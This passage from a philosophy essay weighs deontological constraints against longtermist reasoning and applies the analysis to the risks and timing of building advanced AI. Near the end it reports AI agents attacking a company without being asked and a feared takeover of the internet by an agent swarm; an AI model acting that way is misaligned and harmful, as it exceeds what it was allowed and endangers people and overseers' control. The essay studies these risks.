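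It is also hard to explain why the threshold should be 10,000 and not 9,000 or 20,000. Larry Alexander points out that someone one life short of the threshold could meet it by putting another person in danger, and would then be permitted to kill the innocent person to save everyone else. In the case of extinction, population growth alone could meet the threshold. If only living people count, the killing becomes permissible when the world's population reaches 10 billion. If future lives also count, at a weight of 0.00001, the benefit is 9,000 lives. The killing would then become permissible if scientists learned that the Earth will stay habitable long enough to double the expected number of future lives, which would raise the benefit to 10,000.

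It is also unclear how to reason beyond the threshold. At a weight of 0.01, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth 1,008,000 lives. If ordinary consequentialist reasoning applies once 10,000 lives are at stake, a government may kill up to about a million people for that reduction. If each killing must be justified by a separate 10,000 lives, it may kill at most 100. The second rule protects people better, but it amounts to counting each killing as 10,000 deaths. This illustrates the Stanford entry's worry that threshold deontology could collapse into a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongs.

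### Side effects, surveillance and deception

Future lives make the most difference to whether we may commit grave wrongs as a means to safety. In other cases, saving living people may be justification enough. A government might deflect an asteroid knowing that a fragment will kill someone in a remote area. Most people think we may divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, because the death of the one is not what saves the five. If that reasoning is right, saving 8,000 living people easily justifies deflecting the asteroid. If less serious wrongs need less to justify them, saving those people may also justify lying to a single official.

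Imposing a risk on bystanders can be wrong even when each person's chance of harm is tiny. Suppose a government secretly gives a dangerous test dose to one citizen, chosen by lottery from 10 million. Each person's risk is lower than on many car journeys. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, applies his distinction between improbable and abnormal outcomes to such risks. A crash during a careful drive would be abnormal, but it would not be abnormal for the lottery to pick any particular person, since no name would be more surprising than another. If abnormality matters, we can object to the lottery without objecting to careful driving.

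Mass surveillance does a lesser wrong to many people. Suppose that a programme covers 100 million people and lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and that saving one ten-thousandth of a life would justify reading one person's messages. If the wrongs add up, the programme needs to save 10,000 lives, so the 8,000 living people it would save in expectation are again too few, and future lives make the difference. A deontologist who refuses to add up small complaints would consider each person separately. Each citizen gains a reduction in risk worth $7 at the value of life that Shulman and Thornley use, and many people would want more than that to let a government read their messages.

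Taxes and quarantines also burden people without their individual consent, but voters can find out about them and demand their repeal. Deception and secret surveillance are harder to justify because they take away this chance to object.

### Making the constraint absolute

An absolutist never has to calculate a threshold, since she would not kill an innocent person however many lives it would save. The difficulty with her view is that she must refuse even when the result is a catastrophe. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and in the case of extinction, humanity would literally perish. If killing one person were certain to save humanity, refusing would leave 8 billion people dead, including the person the constraint was meant to protect.

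Some deontologists make an exception when everyone will otherwise die, as when the survivors in a lifeboat will all starve unless they kill and eat one of them. They reason that the killing only hastens a death that would have happened anyway. Deontologists who object mainly to using people as a means do not accept this exception. Even if accepted, the exception would cover the original killing only if extinction were imminent, because the victim could otherwise expect to go on living.

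Another way to soften absolutism is to condemn the act but praise the person who does it. As the Stanford entry remarks, this would leave anyone facing the choice unsure whether to avoid wrongdoing or seek praise.

Absolutists also have difficulty with acts that may or may not violate a constraint. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can stop him only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose we may kill him if he is, but killing him is absolutely wrong if he is innocent. As with lexical priority, forbidding every act that risks violating the constraint is too strict, and forbidding only acts that are certain to violate it is too lax. A probability threshold can permit each of several acts but forbid doing all of them together.

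Huemer applies the problem to criminal justice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, but any court system that convicts people on less than certain evidence will punish some innocent people. An agency that detained people for planning to release a pathogen would likewise detain some innocent people. If it held 1,000 suspects, each 99.5% likely to be guilty, about five would be innocent on average, and the chance that at least one was innocent would be over 99%.

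Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints rest on the status of individual persons, so we should not add together the risks to different people. Each suspect has only a 0.5% chance of being innocent, and if that is low enough to detain him, it does not matter how many others the agency detains. Most people think about courts this way. The drawback is that the reply sets no limit on how many innocent people an agency may detain if the evidence against each suspect is strong enough.

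Pooling is harder to avoid when the same person faces the risk repeatedly. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach imagines a society that runs a small risk each week of causing a child to live in torture. In a less extreme case, a laboratory working on defences against pathogens might have a 0.1% chance each week of poisoning its one neighbour, which adds up to a chance of about 41% over ten years. Lee-Stronach proves that no absolutist theory can give consistent and usable advice in such cases if it judges each act only by its own features, without comparing it with the alternatives.

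He argues that some theories that compare the alternatives avoid the problem. One such theory would forbid any act that fails to minimise wrongdoing. If the government could close the laboratory without risking any wrong, it would have to do so, even though the research might have prevented extinction.

Tarsney defends a probability threshold differently. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game, but you can't remember whether you promised to help a friend paint her house at the same time. If you did promise, helping fulfils an absolute duty, which is better than any amount of enjoyment, and going to the game violates that duty, which is worse than missing any amount. If you didn't promise, the game is better because it is more fun. Helping is better by stochastic dominance if and only if the chance that you promised is at least one half, because only then does it give you at least as good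 a chance as the game of reaching every level of value.

This explains where the threshold comes from, but one half is a very permissive threshold for killing. It would allow a court to execute a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent, which no decent court would do. An absolutist who follows Tarsney would need another reason to demand better evidence.

An absolutist could instead forbid only intended harm to the innocent. People usually know what they intend, so she could refuse to run any risk of violating the constraint and still be able to act. The laboratory, for example, does not intend to poison its neighbour. Huemer notes that people may have unconscious intentions, but thinks the constraint could be limited to conscious ones. A more serious difficulty is that the agency does intend to detain its suspects and is unsure only whether they are innocent.

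### Counting only people's claims towards the threshold

A less drastic defence is to let future lives count when we choose among permissible options, but not when we decide whether to break a constraint. If only people's claims can justify a killing, the killing in the example is wrong even with 10^24 future lives at stake, because it would save only 8,000 living people. A deontologist who accepts this rule could still prefer Programme B to Programme A. Unlike a general ranking of personal claims above impersonal reasons, the rule applies only to breaking constraints.

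The rule makes sense if we owe the victim a justification. We might tell him that 10,000 other people had claims to be saved that were as serious as his own. It would be harder to justify his death to him by pointing out that more people will be born. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a model for this in his account of norms that are reasons for action and also exclude some opposing reasons. According to the Stanford entry, this idea needs considerable elaboration before it can support deontology.

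The protection is limited, though. If the killing lowered the risk of extinction by 1.25 in a million, it would save 10,000 living people in expectation, which would be enough to override the constraint even without counting future lives.

People who will exist whatever we do may also have claims. Suppose the killing would instead lower the chance of a permanent tyranny over 10^14 people by one in a million. It would spare 100 million of them in expectation. Even if Floris is right that future people have a lower moral status now, the total would stay below the threshold only if each of their claims counted for less than one ten-thousandth of a living person's. A claims-only rule may therefore forbid killing to make future lives possible but permit killing to make them better. The non-identity problem might weaken these claims, but a deontologist who relied on that would also weaken the case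 for using innocent means to protect future people from tyranny.

Taken strictly, the rule also forbids too much. In the earlier example, a comet would make everyone infertile in a world where nobody minds. If you could deflect it only by breaking into a locked control room, even the break-in would be wrong, because no living person has a claim that you do so. The obvious fix is to let future lives justify minor wrongs, such as trespass, but not serious ones, such as killing. This requires distinguishing minor from serious constraints, which anyone who uses a sliding scale must do anyway.

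### Denying that there is any reason for an atrocity

If Wiggins is right that beneficence gives us no reason at all to commit an atrocity, then the future lives a killing would secure do not count in its favour, so there is no critical weight to calculate.

Larry Alexander defends the related view that good results cannot help to justify an act if they come from using someone without consent, and that we should discount uncertain results accordingly. If a research project would save 8,000 people in expectation, but 30% of this benefit depends on using unwilling subjects, then only 5,600 of the expected lives would count in the project's favour.

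Wiggins's view leaves it unclear what counts as an atrocity. If beneficence gave no reason to violate any prior duty, we would have to keep a trivial promise even when breaking it would prevent a serious accident, whereas Ross thought we should break it. If the restriction covers only grave wrongs, we have to decide whether killing one person to save 8 billion is one of them. If it is, and no other duty can justify the killing, Wiggins's view is as rigid as absolutism.

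The view also makes regret difficult to explain. A general who refuses to massacre a village, even though he knows it would end a long war, may be sure that he was right and still regret the deaths he could have prevented. It seems natural to say that preventing those deaths was a reason for the massacre, though not a good enough one. Wiggins's defenders could reply that the general can regret the deaths without thinking that preventing them counted in favour of a massacre.

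Restricting beneficence is not enough if the argument for longtermism rests on something else. If we have an impersonal reason to make future lives possible, or a reason to preserve humanity for its own sake, that reason could still favour the killing. The deontologist would have to argue that this reason also disappears when the means are atrocious. That may be easier to argue for a reason based on the value of humanity than for one based on the number of lives, since someone who murders an innocent person to save humanity arguably shows little respect for what makes it valuable.

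### Whether wrongful means would work

MacAskill gives a more practical defence in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that calculations that seem to justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when doing so would have the best consequences. Wrongful acts often fail, and people who discover them lose trust in those responsible. If a health agency exaggerates one epidemic to win funding, the public may ignore its next warning.

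A high chance of failure is not enough to rule out the killing. If *w* is 0.01 and the killing has a one-in-ten chance of achieving its effect, and otherwise changes nothing, it is still worth about 100,000 lives, ten times the threshold. The damage to trust matters much more than the chance of failure, because it could increase the risk of extinction.

Suppose the killing will either lower or raise that risk by one in a million. At the same weight, it passes the threshold if its chance of lowering the risk is above about 50.5%. If that chance is below 50%, the killing makes extinction more likely. To justify the killing, an official would therefore have to predict its effects on a whole society's politics well enough to estimate that chance to within about half a percentage point. If she considered many such acts, she would also tend to pick the ones whose benefits she had most overestimated.

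These are good reasons for officials to follow firm rules against deception and violence, even if they care enormously about the future. But these reasons depend on the facts, and they would no longer apply if an official could be certain that a killing would succeed and stay secret. Most deontologists would also say that they leave out the main objection to killing an innocent person. MacAskill's claim that such harm is plausibly wrong anyway addresses that objection, but a deontologist still has to say when the constraint can be overridden.

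### The fear that longtermism licenses atrocities

Critics think the danger is real because people who expect a vast future will calculate what it justifies and act on the result. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Peter Singer warned that concern about extinction could make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improved humanity's chances of survival. He compared this to how Lenin and Stalin used the goal of communism to justify their crimes. Singer is a utilitarian who rejects side constraints, so his worry is about how people will use the idea. He recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future.

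Émile Torres makes a harsher version of the charge in *Against Longtermism* (2021), citing an example from the mathematician Olle Häggström. In the example, an intelligence chief tells a president that someone in a foreign country is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who he is or where in the country he is. A president who weighs that chance against the number of possible future lives might decide to kill everyone in the country.

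If the country has 80 million people, the attack kills at most 80 million and secures 100 million future lives in expectation, so someone who simply adds up lives would favour it. A deontologist who requires 10,000 lives secured for each victim would need 800 billion, so she would reject the attack. But with 10^24 expected future lives, she would have to permit it if *w* were above about 8 × 10^-7.

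Longtermists reply that Torres quotes them selectively. Torres cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" but leaves out the opening words, which limit the claim to standard utilitarians. Bostrom also called a recoverable catastrophe "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence he wrote that perhaps we should regard both recoverable and existential catastrophes as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Häggström generally supports longtermism and resents how critics use his example.

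These replies correct the record about what Bostrom and Häggström believe, but they do not show that the arithmetic is harmless. Many longtermists are gentle and give generously to charity, but this does little to answer the critics, because they are worried about who might adopt the idea later. Defenders also point out that an autocrat can use almost any ideology as an excuse, but one who appeals to the far future has an unusual advantage, because nobody will live to see whether the promised benefits arrive.

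The best reply to this objection is that longtermism does not require anyone to ignore constraints. Greaves and MacAskill's argument covers only decisions in which no serious constraint applies, so it cannot support the objection. But it also does not imply that constraints hold when the stakes are enormous. A person's other ethical views have to protect constraints in those cases, and a threshold for overriding constraints may not do so if it was never meant to include future lives.

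### People who impose the risk themselves

The victims so far have been innocent, but many deontologists think that someone who wrongly threatens others can become liable to defensive force, meaning that necessary and proportionate force does not violate his rights. If a man is about to release a pathogen that would kill everyone, and nothing less will stop him, a police officer may shoot him. Stopping him from killing one person would be enough to justify this, so she does not need 10,000 lives to be at stake.

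Proportionality is harder to judge when the harm is uncertain. Suppose a scientist plans an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. A pedestrian may not shoot a driver who exposes her to a one-in-a-million risk of death. But the scientist exposes 8 billion people to that risk, which amounts to 8,000 deaths in expectation. So if only lethal force could stop him, whether it would be proportionate depends partly on whether small risks to different people can be added together.

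Future lives should not increase the amount of force to which the scientist is liable, at least if he becomes liable only by threatening to violate people's rights. He does not violate the rights of people who will never exist because of his experiment. Anyone who wants to use more force for the sake of those lives must argue that they override his rights, which brings back the threshold and all its problems.

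Liability also depends on responsibility. A director who conceals evidence of danger has a weaker complaint against defensive force than a technician who reasonably trusts the safety review. Most investors and suppliers contribute too little to be liable to serious harm. Since outsiders can rarely be sure who knew what, they risk attacking someone who is not liable. *Risky Killing* (2017) argues that such a risk counts against an act objectively, even when the act turns out to violate someone's rights. On this view, killing a person who is probably innocent is worse than killing one who is probably guilty, even if both are in fact innocent. Bystanders are not liable, so the constraint against harming them applies in full.

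The requirement of necessity rules out most violence. A government can usually inspect a laboratory, suspend its licence, seize its materials or ask a court to close it. A private citizen can publish evidence, protest or go to the authorities. If he attacks a researcher instead, he uses force while peaceful means remain, usually on disputed evidence and against someone whose colleagues can continue the work. Regulation needs much less justification than violence, because a scientist has no right to expose everyone else to a risk of death and has little ground for complaint if a regulator stops him.

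## What the combined views say about building advanced AI

### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

Programme B asks a government to pay for protection against a danger it did not create, whereas a company that builds an AI system capable of killing everyone creates the danger itself. By not building the system, the company would refrain from endangering people rather than rescue them, much like a driver who stays sober. Whether a developer may impose a risk of extinction is therefore a separate question from whether other people must spend money to prevent one. Latitude in beneficence may excuse a donor who ignores extinction, but it does not excuse a developer, because having done enough good does not entitle anyone to endanger others.

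Some developers believe the danger is large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and its rival OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. These figures are personal judgements about AI in general, and a single company's contribution could be much smaller. But a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and even a risk of one in 10,000 means 800,000.

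The constraint against harm applies more clearly to launching a dangerous AI system than to distant car crashes. Unruh excuses a trip to buy milk because it changes who dies without raising anyone's risk, whereas launching the system raises the risk to everyone alive. A developer can't dismiss a 10% risk as too small to count, since nobody has to accept that much danger to save a stranger. He endangers people even if he doesn't intend their deaths and the AI system would do the killing, just as a man who releases a tiger in a park endangers the people there even if he hopes it won't attack.

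In this case, future lives give the developer a further reason to comply with a constraint, which is unusual. When killing one person would lower the risk of extinction, for example, they count in favour of violating one. A deontologist who doubts that future lives matter much can still object to the launch on behalf of people alive now.

### Surgery without consent

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

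In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below one in three.

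The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him even if the odds are good, and no AI developer has asked the world's 8 billion people for their consent. People's interests also conflict, as Bostrom acknowledges, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. Suppose that waiting a year would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait, because her chance of dying in that year is less than one in 1,000. A man with six months to live should want to launch immediately, but that would endanger her for his benefit.

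A developer could fairly reply that nobody can get consent from everyone, and that requiring it would rule out airliners, since they sometimes crash into houses. Most deontologists accept small risks that people impose on one another for mutual benefit, but a 10% risk of death is far larger than that. A democratic decision might authorise more risk than a company can, though it is doubtful that a majority could impose a 10% risk of death on a minority who voted against it.

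Averages can also obscure who is harmed and who benefits. Bostrom notes that the risk can be interpreted more generally as the expected share of people who die. On that interpretation, a launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the rest 1,400 years of life would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Anyone who accepts side constraints would reject such a launch.

Counting future lives lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose giving someone 1,400 years counts as one rescue, and humanity can expect 10^14 future lives with or without superintelligence. If a new life has a weight *w* of 0.0001 relative to a rescue, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 43%. If *w* is 1, it falls to less than 0.008%.

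Bostrom does not present the model as a guide to policy. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too but set it aside. Under his more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years to test it before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

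### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year. Suppose that AI would prevent 60 million of them, so that postponing it by a year costs 60 million lives. Since extinction would kill 8 billion people, the delay saves more living people than it costs if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. With 10^14 expected future lives, the required reduction is:

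60 million ÷ (8 billion + *w* × 10^14)

A developer who accepts the constraint against harm also has to distinguish between killing people, which he might do by launching, and only allowing them to die of disease, which he would do by waiting. The table shows the required reduction if the two count equally, and if killing a living person counts ten times as much as allowing a death.

| Weight of a new life (*w*) | Deaths count equally | Imposed deaths count ten times |
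|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 points | 0.067 points |
| 1 | 0.00006 points | 0.00006 points |

The constraint makes delay ten times easier to justify if future lives have no weight, but it makes almost no difference if they count fully, because the living are such a small part of the total. If someone already gives imposed deaths ten times the weight, adding a weight *w* of 0.0001 for future lives lowers the requirement only from 0.075 points to 0.067.

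The estimate of 60 million lives lost to a year's delay is close to the maximum, because AI would not prevent every accident or murder, and it could save nobody if it killed everyone first. Its medical benefits might also be modest. If it gave each of the 60 million people ten more years, a year's delay would mean the loss of 600 million years of life. Extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of 8 billion people, so reducing the risk of extinction by just under 0.2 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay.

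Bostrom's timing models make short delays look more harmful than this. They assume that one person in 40 dies each year, or 200 million people in the first year, which is more than three times the actual number. This gives the right average lifespan but overstates how many people die soon. Suppose the risk of extinction at launch is 20% and a year of safety research reduces it to 19%. Under Bostrom's basic formula, it is better to launch immediately. With a more realistic 60 million deaths during the delay, the one-point reduction is enough to justify waiting. Under his formula, waiting is also better when research reduces the risk faster. If the 20% risk halved every year, the best delay would be about two and a half years.

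Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that safe AI might reduce. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that delay is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the risk of launching faster than these other risks accumulate. If the other dangers have a 0.02% chance of causing extinction each year and safe AI would eliminate them, each requirement in the equal-weight column rises by about 0.02 points. This hardly changes the figure of 0.75, but it makes the figure for a *w* of 1 more than 300 times as large. Someone who counts every future life fully is therefore mainly comparing one extinction risk with another.

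Governments should probably use the equal-weight column, because a regulator who permits a launch does not carry it out, and one who forbids it arguably only allows the sick to die. Someone who holds back a lifeguard is normally responsible for the drowning. But if the lifeguard could reach the swimmer only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers, he would have no right to go, and stopping him would not be like killing the swimmer.

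### When future lives favour building

Impersonal reasons can also support building AI if it would make the future much larger or better. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. A deontologist who gives weight to future lives may be tempted to take the same risk.

Suppose humanity can expect 10^14 future lives without advanced AI and 10^24 with it. Suppose also that building it has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that *w* is 0.0001. Building it, rather than never doing so, then adds the equivalent of about 9 × 10^19 rescues and causes 800 million deaths in expectation. A threshold deontologist who required 10,000 lives saved for each person killed would need only 8 × 10^12, so she would have to permit building it.

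In practice, though, the alternative to building AI now is usually building it later. If the good future would last a million years, postponing it by a year loses about a millionth of it. Counting only future lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than one in a million. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective. So impersonal reasons can favour building AI eventually but waiting for now.

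This changes if waiting might forfeit the benefits altogether. Bostrom worries that a pause could become a permanent ban. If a future without AI has negligible value compared with one that has it, a 1% chance of a permanent ban is about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction, and would cancel out the benefit of a pause that lowered the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point.

Deontologists can block the argument for an early launch by holding that only people's claims can justify breaking a constraint. The prospect of 10^24 future lives would then not help justify endangering living people, though it could still add to the reasons for caution. This asymmetry has some basis, because the developer owes his justification to the people he endangers. He could still cite the living people AI would cure, so the rule does not forbid every launch. Ranking all personal claims above impersonal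 reasons would also protect the living, but future lives would then hardly ever add to the case for delay.

On Mogensen's Non-Requiring View, the goodness of future lives can justify an act but never require one. It might therefore help to justify a dangerous AI launch, but it could not oblige anyone to call the launch off. That obligation would have to come from the rights of living people. Someone who holds this view and wants to protect those rights therefore needs a separate limit on what future lives can justify.

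Valuing humanity for its own sake gives less support to building advanced AI. If humanity's survival is worth 10 billion rescues, a year's delay has to lower the risk by 0.33 points to be justified, the same as when *w* is 0.0001. But a more populous future adds nothing to this value, so on Frick's view the main impersonal reason to build AI would be to protect humanity from other threats. A ceiling on the value of future lives can have a similar effect, because if 10^14 lives already reach the ceiling, another 10^24 add nothing.

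Limits on aggregation give less support to the case for delaying AI. Suppose a year's delay would lower everyone's risk of death by one in 1,000. If you would be morally required to accept a risk that small to save a stranger, then under Curran's test your claim is irrelevant when compared with that of a patient who will certainly die without AI's help. But her test is about whom to help, and it does not permit a company to impose the risk, just as Harry's duty to cross the road to help the choking child does not permit a passer-by to push him into the traffic.

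### The defence that someone worse would build it

Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team at Anthropic, says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if one company continues and 12% if it stops, because a careless rival will then build AI instead. By continuing, the company lowers everyone's risk by two percentage points and saves 160 million people in expectation. Since it raises nobody's risk, Unruh's defence of the trip to buy milk also applies to the company. The company also has a better defence than the arms trader, because it isn't helping anyone commit murder.

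The defence depends on facts that the company has a strong financial interest in misjudging. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. If the company's participation brought dangerous AI forward by a year, and another year of research would have lowered the risk by three points, the lost research would outweigh the two-point benefit.

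Even if each company is right that its rivals would carry on without it, several companies can use the defence and together impose a risk that none could justify alone. The defence assumes that rivals will continue, so it would no longer apply if all the companies could agree to stop. A company that relies on it should therefore want such an agreement and be willing to help enforce it.

### The 2026 appeals to slow down

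More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Willison. The signatories warn that AI may advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they want the ability to slow down if necessary but do not call for a pause.

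In early September, state legislators behind three AI safety laws put more of the responsibility on the companies. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to work together to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe resulting from "their rush" to build highly capable systems. This demand resembles a constraint against endangering others more than a request to help protect them.

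Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. As a further reason, he says society must have a say in how people use the technology, which is the closest he comes to requiring consent. He also thinks giving up AI's benefits would be a serious loss, and expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

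If Hubinger's estimate is right and a year's delay would halve the danger, the delay would cut the risk of extinction by at least five percentage points. That is more than six times the 0.75 points needed to justify it when only living people count and imposed deaths have no extra weight. A deontologist could therefore support such a delay without mentioning future generations.

In his November essay, Amodei says he thinks careful choices can make the risks of building AI very small, and he rejects the idea that it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right that developers can control the risk, they are more responsible for it and still have to justify whatever risk remains. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable,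 partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as possible. He thinks nobody should build existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to do so safely, which he expects to take many years.

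The longer the delay, the more the argument for it depends on future lives. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If AI's medical benefits also arrived two months later, at most 10 million more people would die, and lowering the risk by 0.125 percentage points would justify the delay for the sake of the living alone. A ten-year pause could lead to 600 million more deaths. If only the living count and all deaths have equal weight, the pause would have to lower the risk by 7.5 points, or three quarters of a 10% risk. With a *w* of 0.0001, 3.3 points would be enough. A developer who gave imposed deaths ten times the weight of other deaths would need only 0.75 points, even if future lives counted for nothing.
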